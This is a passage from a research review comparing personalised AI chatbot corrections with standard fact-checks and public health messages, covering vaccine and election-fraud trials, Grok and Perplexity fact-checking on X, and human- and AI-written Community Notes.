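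Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) describe that trial in *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging* and set up a fairer comparison. They analysed results from 930 hesitant parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Some parents read official health material of 589 to 680 words, and others talked to one of two GPT-4o chatbots, which wrote 623 words on average. All of these parents had to spend at least three minutes on the task. One chatbot used the model's default style, with long replies and bullet points, and the other wrote short, conversational replies. A fourth group saw no message.

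Parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with no message, the official text raised the rating by about 12 points, the default chatbot by 10.3 and the conversational chatbot by 7.1. Of the two chatbots, only the conversational one had a significantly smaller effect than the text.

The text still raised intentions by 7.1 points after 15 days and 7.4 after 45 days, while neither chatbot had a detectable effect at either follow-up. None of the three increased the number of parents who reported having their child vaccinated. In the journal version of their paper, Sehgal and colleagues conclude that well-designed public health messages may work as well as short chatbot conversations, or better.

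Parents found the default chatbot more empathetic than the official text and spent 70 seconds longer with it, yet they rated the text as more effective. The result for the conversational chatbot also suggests that an informal reply does not necessarily correct more than a thorough one.

The trial was a better test of short conversations than of deep tailoring. Parents wrote only 67 words on average, so the chatbots often had little to respond to. The trial also measured vaccination intention, which is different from belief. The closest measure of belief was parents' ratings of the importance of 13 possible reasons for hesitancy. The text and the default chatbot lowered the average rating, but the conversational chatbot did not.

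*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* describes a much larger trial, which recruited 7,368 Americans in October 2025. Each had a persuasive conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, saw a CDC brochure, or chatted with the model about something else. Compared with the unrelated chat, the persuasive conversation raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and daughters by 7.7, while the brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5.

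The chatbot's lead of about two points was not statistically significant for either sons or daughters. The published p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly −1.3 to 4.7 points for sons and −0.6 to 5.0 for daughters, so a useful advantage is possible but a large one is unlikely. The chatbot was more likely than the brochure to produce rises of more than 30 points. This might happen if a personal answer occasionally removes someone's main objection, but the researchers only looked for the pattern after the trial.

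### Separating tailoring from conversation

An experimenter can test tailoring and conversation separately by adding a single tailored message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, did this in two experiments, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and the other with 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. Besides two control groups, each experiment had four groups in which GPT-4 argued against the participant's position:

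- A single generic message.
- A single message customised with information about the person.
- A six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly.
- A six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change.

The researchers expected the effects to increase in that order. Instead, all four approaches moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither customisation nor conversation clearly added to the effect of the generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points.

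The arguments had similar content in all four groups, which probably affected the result. A chatbot may outperform a fact sheet mainly by supplying evidence that the fact sheet lacks. If so, it would lose its advantage when both present the same arguments. The study measured attitudes to policy, though, and the right evidence may matter more when someone believes a specific falsehood.

Brand and Stafford (2022), in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, used another control that later trials could adopt. Both groups had access to the same questions and answers about the vaccines, but one group could pick the questions that were relevant to them, while the other saw the set in random order.

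### Answering the belief that matters most

*When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) used experiments to test whether an argument's effect depends on which belief it targets. A language model first asked participants about a political attitude they held deeply and the "focal belief" they considered central to it. They then read a model-written factual argument against that focal belief, a similar argument against a relevant "distal belief" they hadn't mentioned, or a placebo text.

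Suppose someone opposes a carbon tax because they think it would destroy jobs. The focal argument would present evidence about jobs, and the distal argument might present evidence that the tax would cut emissions. Both are factual texts written by a model about the same attitude. The comparison therefore avoids the main problem with the dialogue studies, where people who get personal answers also interact more and often spend more time.

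Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they targeted, and the effects were still present a week later. Patrick Liu, one of the researchers, gives the interval as ten days in the version forthcoming in the *American Political Science Review*. The focal arguments changed attitudes more and for longer.

These results suggest that a health department trying to change attitudes needs to know how central a claim is to the reader, but a fact-checker who only wants to correct the claim doesn't. The results may also explain why Lu's vaccine corrections reduced false beliefs without improving attitudes to vaccination, since those attitudes may have been based on something other than the false beliefs.

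Another difference between the two arguments was that participants had just described their focal belief, which could have made them pay more attention to a reply to it or defend the belief harder. The experiments also did not include a standard text shown to everyone. Such a text might have answered the most common focal beliefs without any tailoring.

Another experiment by Liu and Yamil Velez did include a strong generic message, an affordability advertisement that was among the top performers in the 2024 American election. Advertisements tailored to the issues each person cared most about raised support for a hypothetical candidate by over 10 percentage points more than the generic one did. Tailoring to demographics or personality had mixed effects. Fact-checkers can't expect a gain this large because they have to address the claim and can't switch to a subject the reader cares more about,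 as a candidate can.

Challenging a deeply held view could also make people defend it. Liu describes earlier experiments in which GPT-3 wrote arguments against people's core political positions. Attitudes hardened only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic, so a calmly written verdict that addresses a central belief is unlikely to have this effect.

### When a second false claim follows the first

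On social media, a correction often prompts another false claim, and a bot can either answer the new claim or repeat its correction. *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections* (Tang, Burston and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches with 1,576 American parents whose children were not fully vaccinated against HPV.

Parents saw a mock Reddit thread. The opening post claimed that the vaccine increases the risk of multiple sclerosis and other autoimmune diseases. Either a bot called "AI_checker" or an ordinary user corrected the claim, with the same wording in both cases. In longer versions of the thread, someone then objected that their children weren't having sex and so didn't need the vaccine. The bot repeated its first correction, the bot answered the new claim, a user gave that same answer, or nobody replied.

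The table shows how accurately parents judged each claim afterwards, from 1 to 5, with higher scores for firmer rejection of the false claim.

| What parents saw | Autoimmune claim | "Not sexually active" claim |
|---|---|---|
| No thread | 3.26 | 3.58 |
| First claim, corrected by bot | 3.53 | – |
| First claim, corrected by user | 3.34 | – |
| Both claims, second unanswered | 3.46 | 3.60 |
| Both claims, bot repeats itself | 3.42 | 3.45 |
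| Both claims, bot answers the second | 3.47 | 3.58 |
| Both claims, user answers the second | 3.50 | 3.61 |

After the first claim, parents who saw the bot's correction were significantly more accurate than those who saw no thread, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The user's correction had no significant effect. But the difference between the two corrections was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that bots correct people better than users do.

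After the second claim, no version of the thread made parents significantly more accurate about either claim. Tang and colleagues conclude that beliefs became resistant to change once the second claim appeared.

That reading probably understates the first correction's effect. Taken together, the four groups who saw both claims averaged 3.46 on the autoimmune claim, 0.20 points above the parents who saw no thread (95% interval about 0.04 to 0.37). The first correction seems to have kept much of its effect, although each group of about 220 people was too small to show it alone. Tang and colleagues did not plan this pooled comparison, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new sample.

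Parents who saw the second claim go unanswered judged it about as accurately as parents who had never seen it, so there was little harm for either bot to undo. The responsive bot scored 0.13 points higher than the repetitive one, with an interval from about −0.11 to 0.37, so a modest benefit from answering the new claim remains possible.

The responsive bot also tailored its answer to the thread, not to the parents in the study, who were only onlookers and may have had a different worry about the vaccine.

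### Election fraud

*Dialogues on Democracy*, by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, reports two experiments run before the 2024 presidential election with about 1,800 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo replied to each participant's own claim, either with relevant information alone or with arguments that also suited values the participant had described. The comparison group talked to a model that called the claim false but was told not to use evidence or reasoning. The second experiment dropped the values condition and added one in which participants had a conversation about cats and dogs.

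On a scale from 0 to 100, replies based on information lowered confidence in the person's claim by 4.1 points more than the bare denial in the first experiment and by 4.6 points more in the second. They also lowered it by 4.4 points more than the conversation about pets. These differences are significant but small, at less than half the effect on election theories in the original conspiracy research.

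Adding the reader's values did not help. The values version lowered confidence by 2.0 points less than the information version, but the difference was not significant. *Dialogues on Democracy* states in its abstract that both tailored versions outperformed the bare denial, but in its detailed results, the values version's 2.2-point advantage over the denial on this measure was not significant either.

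The bare denial contained no facts, so it is a poor substitute for a standard fact-check. It also came from a different model, GPT-4o. The experiments therefore support giving people evidence, but they can't show whether the evidence has to respond to each person's claim.

### Misconceptions about money

*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) also had no standard corrective text, but it compared several kinds of conversation. Full-time American workers rated ten common financial misconceptions on a scale from −100 to 100, and the experiments focused on the one each person believed most. The prompt for the correcting chatbot, GPT-4o, included finance professors' reasoning about that misconception.

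One experiment, with 721 people in the analysis, tested a chatbot told to correct a misconception that participants held. The comparison groups discussed the misconception with a chatbot that wasn't told to correct it, wrote down their reasons for believing it, or defined unrelated financial terms. The correcting chatbot lowered belief by about 49 points more than defining financial terms did. On average, the other chatbot and the writing exercise made no detectable difference.

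Belief in the misconception strengthened by at least 5 points in 27.6% of cases after the uncorrective conversation, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task. GPT-4o sometimes agreed with these misconceptions when the researchers asked about them directly. A personal reply can therefore do harm if the model fails to identify the claim as false.

Another experiment, with 289 people in the analysis, compared explanations matched to the reader's level of financial sophistication with explanations written for at least three levels above or below it. Matched explanations lowered belief by 54 points. Explanations below the reader's level lowered it by 29 points less, and readers found them less convincing. Explanations above the reader's level did at least as well as matched ones.

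The groups were not comparable, so this result is weaker evidence for matching than it appears. Only fairly sophisticated readers could receive a text three levels too simple for them, and in the team's first experiment, sophisticated readers changed their minds less anyway. The researchers also excluded people after assigning them to groups, keeping only 44% of the matched group compared with 80% of those who received simpler explanations. The matched group may therefore have retained mainly its most engaged members.

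### The comparisons side by side

The last column gives the advantage of the personal or better-targeted answer over the comparison text.

| Study | Comparison text | What was tailored | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism* | Myth-busting fact sheet | Three-round conversation | Confidence in sceptical beliefs | Fell by 6.4%, against under 1.9% |
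| *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* | Textbook refutation | Conversation about the person's misconception | Belief | Larger fall at first and at 10 days, similar at two months |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Official text of similar length | Three-minute conversation | Vaccination intention | Default chatbot not significantly different, conversational one 5.2 points worse |
| *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* | CDC brochure | Conversation | Vaccination intention | 1.7 points for sons and 2.2 for daughters, neither significant |
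| Argyle and colleagues | One generic message | Message content, or a conversation | Policy attitude | No clear advantage |
| *When Information Affects Attitudes* | Argument against another relevant belief | Which belief the argument addressed | Belief and attitude | Both arguments weakened their target belief, focal ones changed attitudes more |
| Tang and colleagues | Repeat of the first correction | Reply to the second claim | Accuracy about the second claim, from 1 to 5 | 0.13 points, not significant |
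| Hopkins and colleagues | Denial without evidence | Information about the person's claim | Confidence in the claim, from 0 to 100 | 4.1 and 4.6 points |
| Ross and colleagues | Explanation below the reader's level | Complexity | Belief, from −100 to 100 | 29 points, between groups that were not comparable |

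## Corrections inside social networks

Most trials comparing personalised answers with standard texts tested people one at a time. On social media, a correction competes with other people's opinions, and readers choose whom to follow. One experiment put a personalised bot into small online networks. X now has both chatbots that check posts on request and public notes written by AI.

### A personalised bot among strangers

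*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* describes an experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 American presidential election. Each session had 10 to 28 participants and three rounds. In each round, participants rated a statement about immigration, inflation, fuel or overpopulation on a five-point scale and explained their rating. They then read other people's answers and rated the statement again. Finally, they saw six answers and chose three of the people who wrote them to follow, which made those people more likely to appear in the next round.

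Before the second rating, the control group read answers from three other participants, while the treatment group read answers from two participants and a bot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The researchers told the bot whether the statement was true. A separate program used each person's demographics and personality to predict which of ten news outlets they preferred and whether appeals to credibility, empathy or evidence would suit them best. The bot searched for relevant articles, summarised them and wrote up to four sentences in the predicted style, as if it were a citizen persuading another.

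Ratings moved 0.35 points towards the truth with the bot and 0.10 without it. (One table in the paper swaps the two groups' labels.) The difference is about half a standard deviation of each person's average change over three statements, so it isn't comparable with the effect sizes for "false" labels, which are measured against the spread of beliefs.

The control group had no bot, so the result can't show what personalisation added. Unlike many of the answers from other participants, the bot's answer was always correct and drew on news articles. A generic bot with the same advantages might have done just as well.

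One result even suggests that tailoring the sources may have been a mistake. People moved further towards the truth when the bot cited outlets with a mix of political leanings than when all the outlets leaned the same way. However, the researchers didn't assign the mix at random, and only about a fifth of the replies they compared cited a mix.

### Whether people kept the bot in their network

People who met the bot followed it little or no more often than if they had chosen at random. The bot was always on their list of six authors, and everyone had to follow three, so someone choosing at random would follow it half the time. Of the people who met the bot, 70.2% followed it at least once, and 54.4% of those followed it in all three rounds, which implies that people followed it in 49% to 60% of rounds. People in the control group followed the most accurate person on their list at a similar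 rate.

The researchers also report that the bot led people to follow more accurate participants. On a scale from 0 (fully accurate) to 4 (fully wrong), the people they followed averaged 1.55 in the treatment group and 2.02 in the control group. But the calculation favours the treatment group because, before averaging, the researchers dropped the most accurate author each person followed. This removed the bot for people who followed it, so both of their human choices still counted, while people in the control group lost their most accurate human choice.

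Suppose three participants score 1, 2 and 3. A control participant who follows all three loses the one who scored 1, which leaves an average of 2.5. A treatment participant who follows the bot and two of the three at random gets 2 on average. This half-point difference appears even though neither person has better judgement, and it could explain a good part of the published gap.

### Who asks Grok and Perplexity to check posts

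On X, users can tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, under a post and ask whether the post is true. Perplexity has a similar bot. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, counted 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. A revised version puts the number at 1,555,275.

People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. Both parties' supporters were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that Community Notes, which need approval from raters with different views, also flag Republicans' posts more often, so the bots' ratings don't necessarily show bias.

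When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false, so a Republican and a Democrat who each asked their preferred bot could get opposite answers.

On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's replies agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The versions of Grok that developers can use directly did better, and their agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly below that 64.0%. In the revised study's sample of 188 posts, Grok 3 nearly matched the fact-checkers. A bot's accuracy on X may therefore depend on how the company sets it up as well as on the model.

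The bots' fact-checks also made people's beliefs more accurate in the team's experiment. But when participants knew which bot had written a check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok, though not to Perplexity. DiGiuseppe and Robison likewise found that a chatbot's perceived politics can weaken its corrections.

### What happened to Community Notes

Volunteers wrote fewer Community Notes after Grok arrived on X in March 2025. According to Indicator, a news site, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the previous three months to estimate how the programme would have developed without Grok. Over the next three months, requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings were all significantly below that estimate. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes and speculated that chatbots may be a substitute for notes.

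Neither team could show that Grok caused the decline. Grok became available across X at once, so there was no similar group of users without it for comparison, and anything else that changed that spring could have contributed. Three months is also a short period from which to project a trend.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analyzed 169,137 exchanges with Grok between March and May 2025 and reached a different conclusion. Posts that attracted more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to get a note that raters found helpful, and the paper describes Grok and the volunteer-written notes as complementary. But the study compares posts with one another, so it would not detect a drop in note-writing across all posts caused by Grok's availability.

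The clearest difference is speed. Grok typically replied within three minutes in that sample, while the first helpful note typically appeared 21 hours after the post. Someone had already asked Grok about 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a helpful note.

Grok also answers questions about far more posts than receive a displayed note. In Wack and Warren's early 2026 sample of 29,294 posts, only 3.3% had one, and there were about 30 Grok answers for each post that did. Grok can tell someone that a post is accurate, but X never displays notes calling a post accurate. Volunteers still wrote 2,981 of these notes on the sampled posts, and raters marked them helpful more often than notes calling a post misleading.

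The two systems sometimes contradict each other. Wack and Warren's percentages imply that Grok had rated as true about a fifth of the posts with a displayed note, counting only posts it rated true or false. Over a third of those notes added context or disputed a detail without denying the main claim, so real contradictions are less common than that.

### How raters approve a note

A Community Note becomes public only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Volunteers rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system can treat as 1, 0.5 and 0. An algorithm then looks for patterns in who agrees with whom. In its basic form, it predicts each rating as:

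Rating = average + rater's leniency + note's general appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

A rater's viewpoint and a note's slant can each be positive or negative. The rating goes up if they have the same sign and down if they have opposite signs. The algorithm estimates these values from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's politics. It selects which notes to display by their general appeal, which is what remains after it accounts for agreement between like-minded people.

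In this invented example, the overall average is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1.

| | Note that pleases one side | Note that suits both sides |
|---|---|---|
| General appeal | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Slant | 0.45 | 0 |
| Rating from the +1 side | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Rating from the −1 side | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Average if 80% of raters are on the +1 side | 0.77 | 0.70 |

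A simple average would rank the first note higher because most raters are on its side, but the algorithm ranks the second higher because it has broader appeal.

This discourages tailoring. If changing a note to suit conservatives makes liberals like it less, the change adds slant without adding general appeal. The best strategy is to write one text that people with opposing views can accept, which everyone then sees. But a correct note stays hidden if one side won't accept any wording.

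### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X began letting approved AI accounts propose notes, which human volunteers rate as usual. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report from the American think tank R Street, compares the AI-written notes with human ones over the seven months to March 2026.

| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Displayed to all users | 18.0% | 8.9% |
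| Found helpful, among notes with a final decision | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Political notes displayed | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Typical length in characters | 363 | 245 |
| Average number of links | 2.2 | 1.4 |

AI-written political notes were nearly three times as likely as human ones to be displayed, although approval from both sides is hard to get on political posts. Raters were less likely to criticise AI notes as biased or speculative. They approved AI notes more often despite their greater length and number of sources. The raters in Trento, however, disliked wordy, fact-filled replies. The two results may not conflict, since even the longer notes are only a short paragraph.

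Part of the AI advantage comes from X's rules. AI accounts can only propose notes that call a post misleading, but 17.6% of the human notes called a post accurate, and X never displays such notes. Excluding them raises the share of human notes displayed from 8.9% to about 11%. The comparison of final decisions has the same problem, because the algorithm can reject a note that calls a post accurate but can't approve it for display.

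AI and human writers also chose different posts. For example, many human notes warned about cryptocurrency scams, which AI accounts rarely covered. R Street compared the two within broad topics, and AI still did better, but posts on the same topic can differ greatly in how easy they are to correct.

The ratings measure whether volunteers found a note helpful, not whether it changed anyone's belief. Unlike most belief experiments, they also capture whether a correction was worth writing. When raters marked an AI note unhelpful, they gave "note not needed" as a reason 50.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for human notes, and some of these AI notes fact-checked jokes.

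### Deployment by late 2026

AI accounts proposed 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. By March they were writing 12.7% of all notes. People kept writing between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month, so AI notes seem to have added to human notes rather than replaced them.

R Street warned that a few unknown operators could come to control much of what users see. DiResta reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (October 2026) that X itself runs the six AI accounts that dominate the programme. The company therefore writes many of the notes and runs the algorithm that selects them. Human raters still have to approve each note, which limits X's ability to push a slanted one but not its influence over which posts get notes.

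DiResta's bot drafts notes on election rumours for human approval. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes what an election official has already said. Even a well-sourced note may fail to win support from raters on both sides. When a rumour spread that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election, people and AI accounts proposed corrections, but none passed the rating process.

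The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard found notes on only 13 of the posts it had identified as spreading false election claims, leaving 93.1% uncorrected two weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. NewsGuard looked only at false posts, so the figure doesn't measure how often notes wrongly flag true ones.

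The Straits Times also reports that Meta started a trial of similar notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries in September 2026, aiming to eventually replace professional fact-checkers there. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, considers such notes an inadequate replacement. Grok remains available on X, but Wack and Warren report that X now limits its replies to paying subscribers when demand is high.

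### What a private verdict loses

Grok posts its replies in public, but Bobek and colleagues found that the typical reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or responses. A Community Note appears directly under the post, so everyone who sees the claim can also see the correction. A verdict in a private chat reaches only the person who asked for it.

*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of a similar programme on the Chinese network Weibo, cites research on "observed correction", in which people learn from seeing someone else corrected. The correction must be visible and clearly connected to the claim. The number of onlookers can easily outweigh any gain from tailoring. Suppose a private verdict lowers belief by 10 points for each of the 50 people who request it, while a public note lowers belief by 1 point for each of 20,000 readers. The note has 40 times the total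 effect.

Private verdicts are also hard to compare. If a chatbot told Democrats that a claim was false and Republicans that it was "not the full picture", neither group would know. On X, outsiders can at least look for such differences. *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025) reports on a study that found inaccurate and contradictory answers from Grok about the conflict. Indicator runs a public dashboard of the posts that attract the most requests, with Grok's typical answer and any Community Notes. Researchers can question a private chatbot using invented reader profiles, but they can't see what it told real people unless the company shares its records.

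Mistakes are also harder to correct in a private chat. Other users can reply to a wrong answer from Grok, and raters can reject a wrong note. In a private chat, only the reader can object, and they probably asked because they didn't know the answer. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested slanted bots in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* and found that wrong verdicts changed people's trust in headlines. Readers also need sources to check a verdict, but only 30.4% of the Grok answers in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link.

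A wrong verdict can do more damage in public than in private, because it will probably mislead more people. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a proposed note that wrongly dated footage of an October 2025 protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the error in a post that has since been deleted.

Some people may also prefer to ask in private. Bobek and colleagues suggest that people may avoid using Grok repeatedly because relying on AI in public could harm their reputation. Someone who half-believes a conspiracy theory has even more reason to ask privately. A publisher could keep the conversation private but put the veracity label, the evidence and every tailored version of the verdict on a public page. Outsiders could then check whether different groups were getting different facts, and report errors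 for the publisher to fix in every version.
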